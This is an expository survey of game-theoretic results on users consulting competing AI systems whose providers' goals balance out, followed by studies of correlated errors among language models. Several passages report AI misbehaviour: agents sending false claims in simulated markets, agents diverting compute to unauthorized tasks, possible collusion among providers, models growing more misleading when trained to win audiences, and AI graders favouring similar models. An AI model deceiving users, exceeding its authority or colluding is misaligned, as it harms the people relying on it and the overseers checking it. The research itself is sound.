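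The advisers may also share a mistaken prior. If both believe that the report is right 95% of the time, they will agree on 95% or 5%, and their average squared error will rise from 0.16 to about 0.18. Talking to each other won't reveal the mistake, but a record of past outcomes could, because events they gave a 95% probability would have happened only 80% of the time. The approach in *Collaborative Prediction* has this advantage, but it requires many similar cases whose outcomes someone eventually observes. Even then, it can't correct for a side effect that is missing from both advisers' data.

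## Applying the condition to competing AI systems

The pooling results assume honest parties, but a company that sells an AI system may have goals that differ from its users' goals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues ask whether a user who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares her goals, can do as well as she would with a single system that did.

### The model

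The user, Alice, has some information x_A, such as a patient's symptoms. Several providers offer AI systems, which all have the same information x_B, such as the medical literature. Nobody knows the state y. Alice's utility u(a, y) and each provider's utility Uᵢ(a, y) depend only on the state and on the action a that Alice takes, and they range from 0 to 1. The game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system will continue any conversation. All the providers choose at the same time.
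2. Alice learns the rules. She decides how to talk to the systems and how to act on their answers.
3. Chance picks the state, and Alice and the systems receive their information.
4. Alice talks to each system privately for a fixed number of rounds, then acts.

Committing to a rule represents training and deploying a model. The providers are in equilibrium if none would gain by deploying a different rule, given how Alice would respond. Collina and colleagues compare her utility in equilibrium with the first-best and with what she would get from a single perfectly aligned system, whose provider shares her utility function. The aligned-system benchmark may be lower than the first-best, because short conversations or a narrow range of messages can limit even an aligned system.

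### Market alignment

The main assumption concerns the providers as a group. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

The number ε is the *alignment error*. Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical AI systems that drug companies create or sponsor. Suppose there are three drugs, and a patient's benefit from treatment is between 0 and 0.7. Each provider's utility is that benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Each drug has one sponsor, so the average of the three utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks. Setting c to −0.1 cancels the added 0.1, so the alignment error is zero even though every provider is biased.

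This balance depends on the doctor's options and on who is in the market. If she can also prescribe nothing, the average bias is 0.1 for any drug and 0 for no drug. The best constant is then −0.05, which leaves an error of 0.05 in both cases.

| Systems available | Doctor's options | Alignment error ε | Most she can lose (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each drug | Three drugs | 0 | 0 |
| One for each drug | Three drugs or nothing | 0.05 | 0.10 |
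| For two of the drugs | Three drugs or nothing | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| For one of the drugs | Three drugs or nothing | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Three that each gain 0.3 from any prescription | Three drugs or nothing | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The last row resembles the pharmacist's position, where all the advisers want the sale. A fourth adviser with the same bias would not reduce the error.

Providers don't need to care much about the user. The weights can add up to more than 1, as Collina and colleagues note, so small shared concerns can count for more. Suppose one provider wants a judge to convict, another wants her to acquit, and each gives 99% weight to that wish and 1% to a correct verdict. Their opposing wishes add up to a constant, so 50 times the sum of their utilities equals the judge's utility plus a constant. But multiplying by 50 also turns a leftover bias of 0.001 into 0.05. If neither provider cared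 about the truth, no weights would work and the theorem would not apply, although Ravindran and Cui's result on opposed senders would.

The condition might also hold because developers try to build aligned systems and miss in different directions. If each provider's utility function is an independent random draw that matches the user's on average, then with m actions and n states the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of systems exceeds

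ln(2mn/δ) / (2ε²)

With two actions, two states, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, this takes just over 1,000 systems. Developers who use similar data and methods probably don't make independent errors, and adding more systems doesn't remove a bias that all of them share.

### Why a provider would break ranks

The first theorem assumes that any one system could, by itself, teach Alice which action is best for her. In every Nash equilibrium, her utility V is then at least the first-best utility, OPT, minus 2ε. The proof considers what would happen if one provider switched to the rule an aligned provider would choose:

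1. Alice could ignore the other systems and learn her best action from this one, so after the switch she gets OPT.
2. She acts on what she learns, whoever teaches it to her, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches.
3. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore no higher after a switch than before.
4. That average, plus c, is always within ε of Alice's own utility. So OPT − ε ≤ V + ε, which gives V ≥ OPT − 2ε.

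If Alice were doing badly, informing her would raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, so at least one provider would gain by informing her.

Collina and colleagues use a courtroom example to show that the providers must take each other into account. The judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor earns the same as the judge if she convicts, the defense lawyer earns the same as the judge if she acquits, and each otherwise earns nothing. The lawyers' payoffs add up to hers, so market alignment is exact. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge acquits when the odds are even.

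Suppose each lawyer reports as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. That report leaves the judge undecided, so she acquits everyone who receives it.

| | Judge | Prosecutor | Defense lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reports as if alone | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
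| Either reveals everything | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The judge earns 5/3, no more than she would without any advice. But the first row isn't an equilibrium, because once the prosecutor realizes what the defense lawyer is doing, he can double his payoff by revealing everything.

Many of the earlier honesty results allowed a useless equilibrium alongside the honest one. This theorem rules that out because it covers every Nash equilibrium, but it requires the systems to have identical information. If two systems each held one bit of an XOR, and Alice had no information of her own, neither could inform her on its own. Silence from both would then be an equilibrium even if both providers were perfectly aligned. Alice does best in a market where providers with different goals offer systems that have the same information.

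### Where information substitutes enter

If a system can send Alice everything it knows, the first theorem applies without the substitutes condition. In the second result, Alice and an honest system can only take turns stating the expected utility of each action. They will come to agree, but they may agree on the wrong estimate. Collina and colleagues therefore assume that Alice's information and the systems' information are rectangle substitutes for estimating the utility of each action, under squared error.

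This assumption ensures that an honest provider would succeed in informing Alice, while market alignment ensures that some provider would gain by doing so.

If Alice, like the pharmacist, has no information of her own, the condition holds automatically. She needs only one honest statement of the expected utilities to decide what to do, regardless of how the systems arrived at it.

The condition is more doubtful when Alice knows her own situation and the system knows general facts. Suppose a doctor knows which of two gene variants her patient has, and the system knows which variant the drug works for. Each gives the drug a 50% chance of working, so if they exchange only estimates, they agree at once and learn nothing, even if the provider is perfectly aligned. Collina and colleagues consider the condition reasonable when both parties observe noisy versions of the same thing, which is closer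 to getting a second opinion than to this example.

### The bound and its price

The second result also replaces Alice's rule of always taking the action that looks best with *quantal response*, in which she chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated utility). Without this smoothing, a tiny difference in her estimates could change her action, and the outcome might then depend on which provider had informed her. Smoothing lowers her expected utility by at most ln(m)/λ when she has m actions. With two actions, a λ of about 13.9 keeps the loss to at most 0.05. If one action is better by 0.1, she then chooses it 80% of the time.

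After K rounds, the guarantee is

V ≥ OPT − 2ε − ln(m)/λ − [ 20z + e^(40λz) − 1 ] − 3δ

where z = (3m / Kδ)^(1/6) and δ is the chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement. The term in square brackets is the conversation error. Suppose there are two actions, λ is 13.9 and δ is 0.01. To keep the conversation error below 0.05, z must be at most about 0.000085, which takes

K ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ rounds

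A system that completed a billion rounds a second would need about 50 billion years to guarantee that Alice comes within 0.13 + 2ε of the first-best. Even if she accepted a total loss of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.20 for smoothing, 0.15 for failures and 0.20 for conversation error), she would still need about 5 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

These figures are worst-case guarantees, not estimates of how long useful conversations take. They are so large because the proof combines a slow rate of agreement with a cube-root bound on accuracy and multiplies the remaining error by 40λ. Under exact rectangle substitutes, the system's first exact and honest statement gives Alice the pooled estimate. She then knows her best action, so the first theorem applies and limits her loss to 2ε, and she doesn't need quantal response or a longer conversation.

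A more serious weakness is that the bound tolerates only very small departures from the substitutes condition. Any shortfall in the inequality adds directly to Frongillo and colleagues' limit on average squared error. To keep the conversation error below 0.05 in the example, the shortfall would have to be less than one-millionth, but it was 0.09 with the shared coin and private bits.

### Two steps that need repair

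Two steps in the derivation go beyond the results they cite. In the first, Collina and colleagues restate Frongillo and colleagues' limit on the average squared error as a limit on the error in every case. They state that if Alice and the system are within ζ of each other, both are within 10ζ^(1/3) of the pooled estimate. But even if the gap between the two never exceeds ζ, the original theorem only limits the average squared error to about 6.3ζ^(2/3), which allows errors above 10ζ^(1/3) in up to 6% of cases.

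The gap can be closed by working with averages until the last step and only then allowing for rare large errors. With this correction, the worked example still takes about 10²⁷ rounds.

The second step extends the argument from one conversation to several. The agreement theorem covers Alice and a single system, but in the game she talks to all the systems, and what she tells each one reflects what she has heard from the rest. The other systems also know x_B, so her statements now depend on the systems' information as well as her own. The accuracy theorem requires the possibilities that remain after each message to form a rectangle, and they may no longer do so.

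Alice can avoid this by keeping the conversations separate. She tells each system only what follows from her own information and from that conversation, and combines everything at the end. The two-party theorems then apply to each conversation, and the other conversations can only improve her final estimate on average.

### Choosing a single system

The third result holds however anyone's information is related. Once the providers have committed, Alice evaluates every system and uses only the one that would serve her best. In every equilibrium, she gets at least what a perfectly aligned system would give her, minus 2ε. If she were getting less, any provider could get her to choose its system by switching to the aligned rule. The outcome would be the same whichever provider switched, and the rest of the earlier proof applies.

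| Alice's approach | Assumption about information | Benchmark | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks to all and takes the best action | Any one system could teach her that action | First-best | 2ε |
| Talks to all, states honest estimates, uses quantal response | Hers and the systems' are rectangle substitutes | First-best | 2ε plus smoothing, conversation error and failures |
| Picks the best single system | None | One aligned system | 2ε |

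The last guarantee uses an aligned system as its benchmark, so if the channel is too narrow for that system to help her, competition won't help her either.

Gradwohl and colleagues' similar result required some chance that each expert shared the receiver's interests. Here, all providers can be known to be biased, as long as their biases balance. The condition also only needs to hold for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under the aligned rule. In simulations of this game, Collina and colleagues found that competition reliably helped when market alignment held but not always when it failed.

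In the model, providers care about what Alice does, not whether she picks them. A fee for being picked would strengthen the result, because a rival that switched to the aligned rule would also gain the fee. If the fee is large enough compared with ε, Alice does at least as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned system.

A user does much worse without competition. In Yachbes and Tardos's model, a single provider that wants as many "yes" answers as possible closes at most half the gap between the user's original accuracy and the perfect accuracy she would get from an aligned system.

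The proof uses a simple trick that the provider can always use. The system draws a second, random set of answers and shows the user both sets without saying which is real. She is then willing to say "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The provider's best policy must produce at least as many "yes" answers as this trick, which limits how accurate the user can be.

Under this limit, her accuracy can rise by at most 50%, from half the answers right to three-quarters, but the true maximum may be lower. In the paper's best example, with six related questions, her accuracy rises by 8/31, or about 26%.

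### When the systems know different things

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) let providers have different information, and each user again picks one system. They compare the user's outcome with what she would get from an aligned system that had only the providers' *common* information, meaning any signal that every provider could reproduce with the same accuracy.

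Two independent 80% forecasters have an 80% forecast in common, because either can supply one. The benchmark is therefore the value of a single forecast. An 80% forecaster and a 60% forecaster have only a 60% forecast in common, and the holders of two XOR bits have nothing useful in common. The theorem's guarantee therefore weakens as the overlap in the providers' knowledge shrinks.

The definition of common information compares signals given the state but ignores the user's own information, so it can mislead when her information complements a provider's. Suppose the state is the XOR of her bit and one provider's bit, while the other provider has only a coin toss. Given the state, the provider's bit and the coin toss are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so they look the same under the definition. But she could work out the state by combining the provider's bit with her own, while the coin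 toss would give her no information about it.

*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* models two sellers who each know only their own product's quality. The buyer wants a good product, and each seller only wants to be chosen. Suppose each product is good with probability 50%, independently, and the buyer chooses at random between two products she knows are good. If both sellers are honest, each makes the sale 37.5% of the time. A seller who always claims his product is good makes the sale 50% of the time, because when the other product is bad, the buyer will still take one with even odds of being good. If 80% of products are good, an honest seller makes the sale 48% of the time, and one who always claims his product is good makes it only 20% of the time.

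If the buyer takes the best option, honesty is therefore an equilibrium only for some priors. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* proves that she can make honesty an equilibrium for any prior and still earn the most possible by committing in advance to a suitable rule for choosing.

### Many users and one model

The personalization paper also covers users who want different things from one another. In one version of the game, a provider can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with memory might. In the other, everyone gets the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download.

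Under the paper's weaker condition, each provider's utility is a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern her. With personalization, this guarantees that every user does nearly as well as the benchmark in every equilibrium, but without it there may be an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything.

Suppose the state is equally likely to be any of 20 numbers. Each of two users earns 1 for naming the number and 0.1 for abstaining. Both providers know the number. The first provider gets 0.25 if user 1 names it and 0.75 if user 2 abstains, and the second has the opposite preferences.

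| | Each user gets | Each provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone, both providers silent | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| One rule for everyone, either provider reveals the number | 1 | 0.25 |
| Personalized rules in equilibrium | 1 | 0.25 |

If each provider must use one rule for all users, neither wants to share information, because informing the user it wants to help would also inform the other user. With personalization, the first provider informs user 1 and the second informs user 2. Both users benefit, but both providers are worse off than if they had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to markets where firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their profits.

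A stronger condition protects users even when everyone gets the same rule. Each provider's utility must be close to a non-negative combination of the users' own utilities, and every user must matter to at least one provider. If one rule, such as revealing everything, is best for all users, they all do nearly as well as the benchmark. If no such rule exists, a provider can have its system ask who the user is and then treat her accordingly. She has no reason to lie, because the treatment meant for her is the best one available to her. Asking uses one round of conversation, so the guarantee is slightly weaker.

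A new user can undo this protection. In an example with one provider, a user earns 1 for the right answer and 2/3 for abstaining, and the provider does best by informing her. If a second user joins whom the provider wants to keep uninformed, the provider does best by revealing nothing to anyone, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalization, the original users keep their guarantee no matter who joins.

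### Commitment, beliefs and coordination

The deviation argument requires Alice to notice when a provider becomes honest. If she can't see the conversation rules, she may ignore every system, and the equilibrium of empty praise returns. Collina and colleagues defend assuming commitment because AI models are expensive to train, stay fixed once deployed and retain little information between sessions. They expect cheap-talk models to become more relevant as AI agents change more over time. Cheap talk already comes close to describing the case where a provider can quietly alter a system after users have tested it.

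*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) suggests what may happen without commitment. Competing language-model agents with separate principals exchanged 2,583 emails in simulated markets, and 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. Most of these made false factual claims, even though verification was available. Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one, and more capable models were no more honest. The experiment shows that competition alone is not enough to keep agents honest, but it doesn't test the theorem, because nothing ensured that the agents' interests balanced out in anyone's favor.

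Alice must also form correct beliefs, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this and equilibrium play both require a lot of calculation. The version in which she picks one system is fairly robust to errors in her beliefs. Suppose she misjudges the value of each system by at most r but makes good use of the one she picks. If she were losing more than 2r, she would still choose a provider that switched to the aligned rule. Her loss is therefore at most 2ε or 2r, whichever is larger. If the alignment error ε is 0.03 and she judges systems to within 0.05, she loses at most 0.10.

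A Nash equilibrium rules out gains only for a provider who changes strategy alone. In the example with two users and personalized rules, both providers would earn 0.75 instead of 0.25 if they agreed to stay silent. Each would be tempted to break the agreement, but providers who interact repeatedly could punish one that did. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that AI agents should have to be certified before they make market decisions.

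Coordination doesn't always hurt the user. In the courtroom example, the two lawyers together earn 5/3 when they report as if alone and 2 when they reveal everything, so a pair who could share their earnings would agree to disclose. The effect of coordination depends on whether the group's objective weights its members' utilities so that their average matches the user's.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds a similar ambiguity in a model of computing capacity rather than advice. In the model, AI agents divert some of their firms' capacity to unauthorized tasks. As useful work becomes scarcer, its market price rises, which partly restrains them. A single controller of many firms' agents would take into account that diversion lowers those firms' wage bill but raises their risk of a common loss. Putting more firms' agents under one controller can therefore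 increase or reduce diversion.

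## Measuring overlap and diversity among real AI systems

The theorems take the parties' information and goals as given, but for real AI systems someone has to measure both. Overlapping knowledge is easier to measure than goals, because an evaluator can test systems on questions with known answers. For example, the pharmacist could ask two systems whether older drugs work and compare their answers with the results of later trials, provided those results were not in either system's training data.

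### Estimating what a second system adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate how much a source of information could improve on the decisions people already make. They fit one prediction to the decisions alone and another to the decisions plus the source, then compare the payoffs from acting on each. The same method can test whether two systems, A and B, are substitutes:

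1. Collect questions with known answers, and record each system's answer before it sees the other's.
2. On some of the questions, fit the best prediction of the correct answer from neither system, from A, from B and from both.
3. On the remaining questions, take the decision that each prediction favors and record the receiver's payoff. The averages estimate V(none), V(A), V(B) and V(A, B).
4. Check whether B adds at least as much alone, V(B) − V(none), as it adds to A, V(A, B) − V(A).
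5. Repeat the comparison within subsets of the questions.

Guo and colleagues also check that the predictions are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Otherwise the receiver would be acting on beliefs that the data don't support.

The table shows the results the procedure would give, using squared error, for two systems that are each right 80% of the time about events with even odds.

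| How the errors are related | Both wrong | First system adds | Second system adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 0% | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Independent | 4% | 0.090 | 0.042 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Identical | 20% | 0.090 | 0 |

All four pairs are substitutes. The condition for substitutes sets an upper limit on how much the second system may add but no lower limit, so a system that merely repeats the first one's answers meets it by the widest margin. Meeting the condition is therefore no reason to buy a second system. The receiver should look at how much the second system adds, which falls by more than half when the error correlation rises from 0 to 0.5.

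Error correlation and substitutability are different properties. Suppose two systems are each right 60% of the time but are never wrong together. The first adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.04, which makes them complements. The second adds more because the receiver can be certain whenever the two agree.

Smaller effects take more test questions to detect. If the systems' errors are independent, it takes about 50 questions to put the gap between the two gains two standard errors above zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 230 to show that the second system adds anything. Both figures assume that the fitted predictions are exactly right, so real tests need more.

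Each subset of questions needs its own sample, which limits how finely anyone can divide them. The most useful subsets group questions by what the receiver might already know, such as the topic or system A's answer. Shah and colleagues show that the same two sources can be substitutes or complements depending on the receiver's beliefs, so questions that look nearly settled should be tested separately from open ones. Only a test within subsets would detect a case like the shared coin with private bits.

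For probability forecasts, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give a shortcut that needs only two averages per subset. Let g be the forecast the receiver already has, f the new system's forecast and y the outcome. If she moves g toward or away from f by the best fixed fraction of the gap, her squared error falls by

gain = ( E[ (f − g)(g − y) ] )² / E[ (f − g)² ]

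Disagreement therefore helps only if it is related to the existing forecast's errors. The formula can understate what a second system adds. For the independent 80% forecasters, it gives 0.029 instead of 0.042, because when both forecast 80%, their weighted average is still 80%, while the pooled estimate is 94%.

All these methods measure only the information in the systems' answers, which may be less than what the systems know. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of two independent fair bits, and each of two systems sees one bit. Both systems always answer "50%", so the test finds that neither adds anything and counts them as substitutes, although their information is as complementary as possible. Using the evidence the systems cite, along with their answers, as inputs to the fitted predictions could reveal the problem.

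### What AI adds to what people know

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that benchmark scores measure the value of an AI system's information on its own, while a user cares about how valuable that information is when combined with her own. Guo and colleagues tested this difference with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI system's prediction. Two AI systems were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, while the other used only features that people understood.

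The researchers estimated that the first system's predictions could reduce people's average error by 4.6 percentage points, and the second's by 2.0, if people combined them optimally with their own first guesses. In practice, people improved by 6.2 points with the first system and 6.0 with the second. The difference was larger when the display also highlighted where the system's information went beyond theirs, with improvements of 6.9 points for the first system and 5.3 for the second.

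People often fail to use all the information in an AI system's predictions. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%, whereas the receiver in the theorems would have used all the information in the predictions. In a separate test on chest X-rays, radiologists' reports and each of five AI models contained information that the other lacked.

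Tiwari and colleagues combined four language models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best language model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but adding the models still reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.35%. The models made larger corrections in markets and crowds with few participants. We would expect this if larger crowds' forecasts already included more of the models' information, although Tiwari and colleagues caution that participation isn't a direct measure of accuracy.

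They also found that combining a model's forecast with an existing one was about half as valuable if the model had seen the existing forecast first. An ideal Bayesian would add her own information to the forecast she saw, but these models apparently lost some of theirs. This is why the procedure above records each answer separately.

The receiver may also not know how accurate an AI system is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a receiver who knows only that the system's answers have at least some minimum correlation with the truth. If the system's errors are unrelated or negatively related to hers, she can use its answers in a way guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively related, she has that guarantee only if the overlap in errors is small enough relative to the minimum correlation and to the noise in her own judgment. On forecasting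 and social science benchmarks, they found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently eliminate it.

### How often language models err together

The largest of these measurements comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 42% across 349 models on one leaderboard and 60% across 71 models on another. If wrong answers were random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%. More accurate models picked the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

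Correlated errors matter to a receiver who treats agreement between systems as confirmation. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers are random, an answer they share is right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they pick the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, a shared answer is right only 91% of the time.

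Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from *error consistency*, defined as

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance given their accuracy. For two 80% systems, c_exp is 0.68, so k is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models give each option. Among 130 models, those in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

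Similar errors also make AI systems less useful for checking one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

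Newer models still fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen measured how often every model failed on the same question. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers.

| Task | Models | Best single model right | At least one model right | All wrong |
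|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

The mathematics figure is based on only 17 questions and the programming figure on five. Question format also affects the results. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, every model got ten of them wrong, though at least one model had answered each of those ten correctly in multiple-choice form. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will probably guess right.

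Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the systems in a group are wrong at once. Suppose three systems are each wrong half the time, and any two systems' errors are independent. If all three errors are independent, the systems are all wrong 12.5% of the time. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the other two is wrong, they are never all wrong. If it is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, they are all wrong 25% of the time. In Chen's mathematics test, a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 systems would be wrong at once on about 2% of questions, less than half the actual figure.

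Chen's ceiling applies to choosing among answers, not to pooling evidence. In the distorted sales figures example, both advisers' first answers were wrong, but they reached the right one by talking further.

Simple voting can also do worse than the best model. In a test with 15 models, Chen found that a majority vote among three was on average 2 points less accurate than the best of the three on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones. But when the models were about equally accurate, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

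Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, measured which models were hardest to replace when forecasting 113 events. They formed teams of five forecasts from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained for forecasting. They used a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best possible team score by about 1.7 points. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two were close substitutes. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts were less similar to the others'. The sample was small, and Aitchison and colleagues treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact numbers.

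### Correlations that overstate the overlap

High correlations between forecasters' errors can be less striking than they look, because all forecasters share the uncertainty in the outcome. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise. But by the same measure, the errors of the independent forecasters who are each right 80% of the time have a correlation of 0.64, even though the second forecaster adds nearly half as much as the first.

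*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a related problem. It estimates that five models' answers are worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, but it bases this on the correlation between the answers rather than between their errors. Five perfect models would always agree, so this method would count them as a single evaluation.

Numerical estimates avoid both problems because the true value is fixed and known. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions. If n equally accurate estimates have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

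n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.65, 15 models are worth about 1.5 independent models, and even a million would be worth no more than 1.54.

Buying models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. Chen found only slightly higher error correlations within model families than between them, 0.53 against 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.40 against 0.38 on another. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes an estimate of how differently models generate their outputs. Across 38 models, this estimate helped predict shared failures even after accounting for capability and the outputs' similarity in meaning.

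Measures of agreement between models can also miss a gap in knowledge that the models share. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested nine models on 2,005 cancer-care items, distinguishes two reasons why adding models may solve few new items. The models may be redundant, meaning that they usually get the same items right, or they may share a blind spot, meaning that they often differ in which items they get right but still leave the same items unsolved.

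Shared errors are consistent with the theorems about competing AI systems, but they lower the benchmarks those theorems use. Competition might make every provider honest and still leave the user with a wrong answer, because all the providers make the same mistake.

### Whether the systems' aims balance out

Collina and colleagues tested a different kind of diversity. They asked whether some weighted combination of simulated providers' imperfect goals comes close to the user's, a condition called market alignment.

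In the first test, GPT-4.1 mini represented the "user" and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. It was told to judge right and wrong like an ordinary person relying on intuition. The "providers" were 100 copies of the same model, given reworded versions of that instruction. In the second test, the providers rated films from the MovieLens dataset, and average human ratings represented the user. In both tests, the researchers used some of the items to choose non-negative weights for the providers, then measured the error on the rest.

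With all 100 providers, the best weighted combination had about 52% less average squared error than the best single provider on ETHICS and 75% less on MovieLens. Typical error fell by about 31% and 50%, respectively. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single provider. On average, the best combination gave weight to only about 18 providers on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens.

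A provider that rewords the user's own instruction may be easier to correct than one built to sell something. Collina and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, and got similar results. However, one of the six ethical characters was an "everyday intuitionist", which closely resembles the simulated user.

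They also used opinion polls that nine language models and many people had answered. For each number of models, they fitted weighted combinations to the answers of 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys. The best combination consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model. Part of this gain may come from hedging, because a combination that spreads its weight over several answers has a lower squared error when it is wrong than a model that is confident in one.

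These tests examine the diversity of the systems' aims, not whether their information is substitutable. The systems had no private evidence, held no conversation and had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. The tests also measure average error, while the theorem's alignment condition limits the largest error over every action and state. A combination that matches the user on most films could still be far off on one, and the guarantee would depend on the error for that film.

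The tests also give little evidence that real developers' mistakes cancel out. For example, all three forecasters in Spiro's study overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average, so any weighted average of their forecasts overestimates it by at least 7 points on average.

### What happened in simulated markets

Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for the game in which the user picks one system. In their simplified version, the user had no information of her own and each provider sent a single recommendation. The games had up to six providers, three to five states and three to nine actions. One set of utilities came from MovieLens, and the rest were synthetic.

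They computed the user's worst equilibrium and also simulated how competition might unfold. Each provider started with the reporting rule it would use as a monopolist, and the user picked the one that was best for her. Providers she hadn't picked could then offer a rule that was better for both her and themselves, until none wanted to change. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and sometimes no better. Adding a second provider often helped her considerably.

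The simulation results confirm that the guarantee holds in small games and is often pessimistic. But because the simulated providers were optimization procedures with known goals, the results don't test whether companies or language models would find the same equilibria.

More models also don't guarantee more choice. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose which model to offer. In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. With two models available, each platform offers a different one, and the average quality that users get is 0.85. When a third model that does well with both groups becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and average quality falls to 0.84. This can't happen in Collina and colleagues' simulations, because every provider that enters their market stays available.

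### When models compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested competition in which the audience picks the winner. They had two language models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people who compared two messages and picked one. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning messages. The other also taught them to predict what the audience thought of each message.

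GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages with false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
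| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

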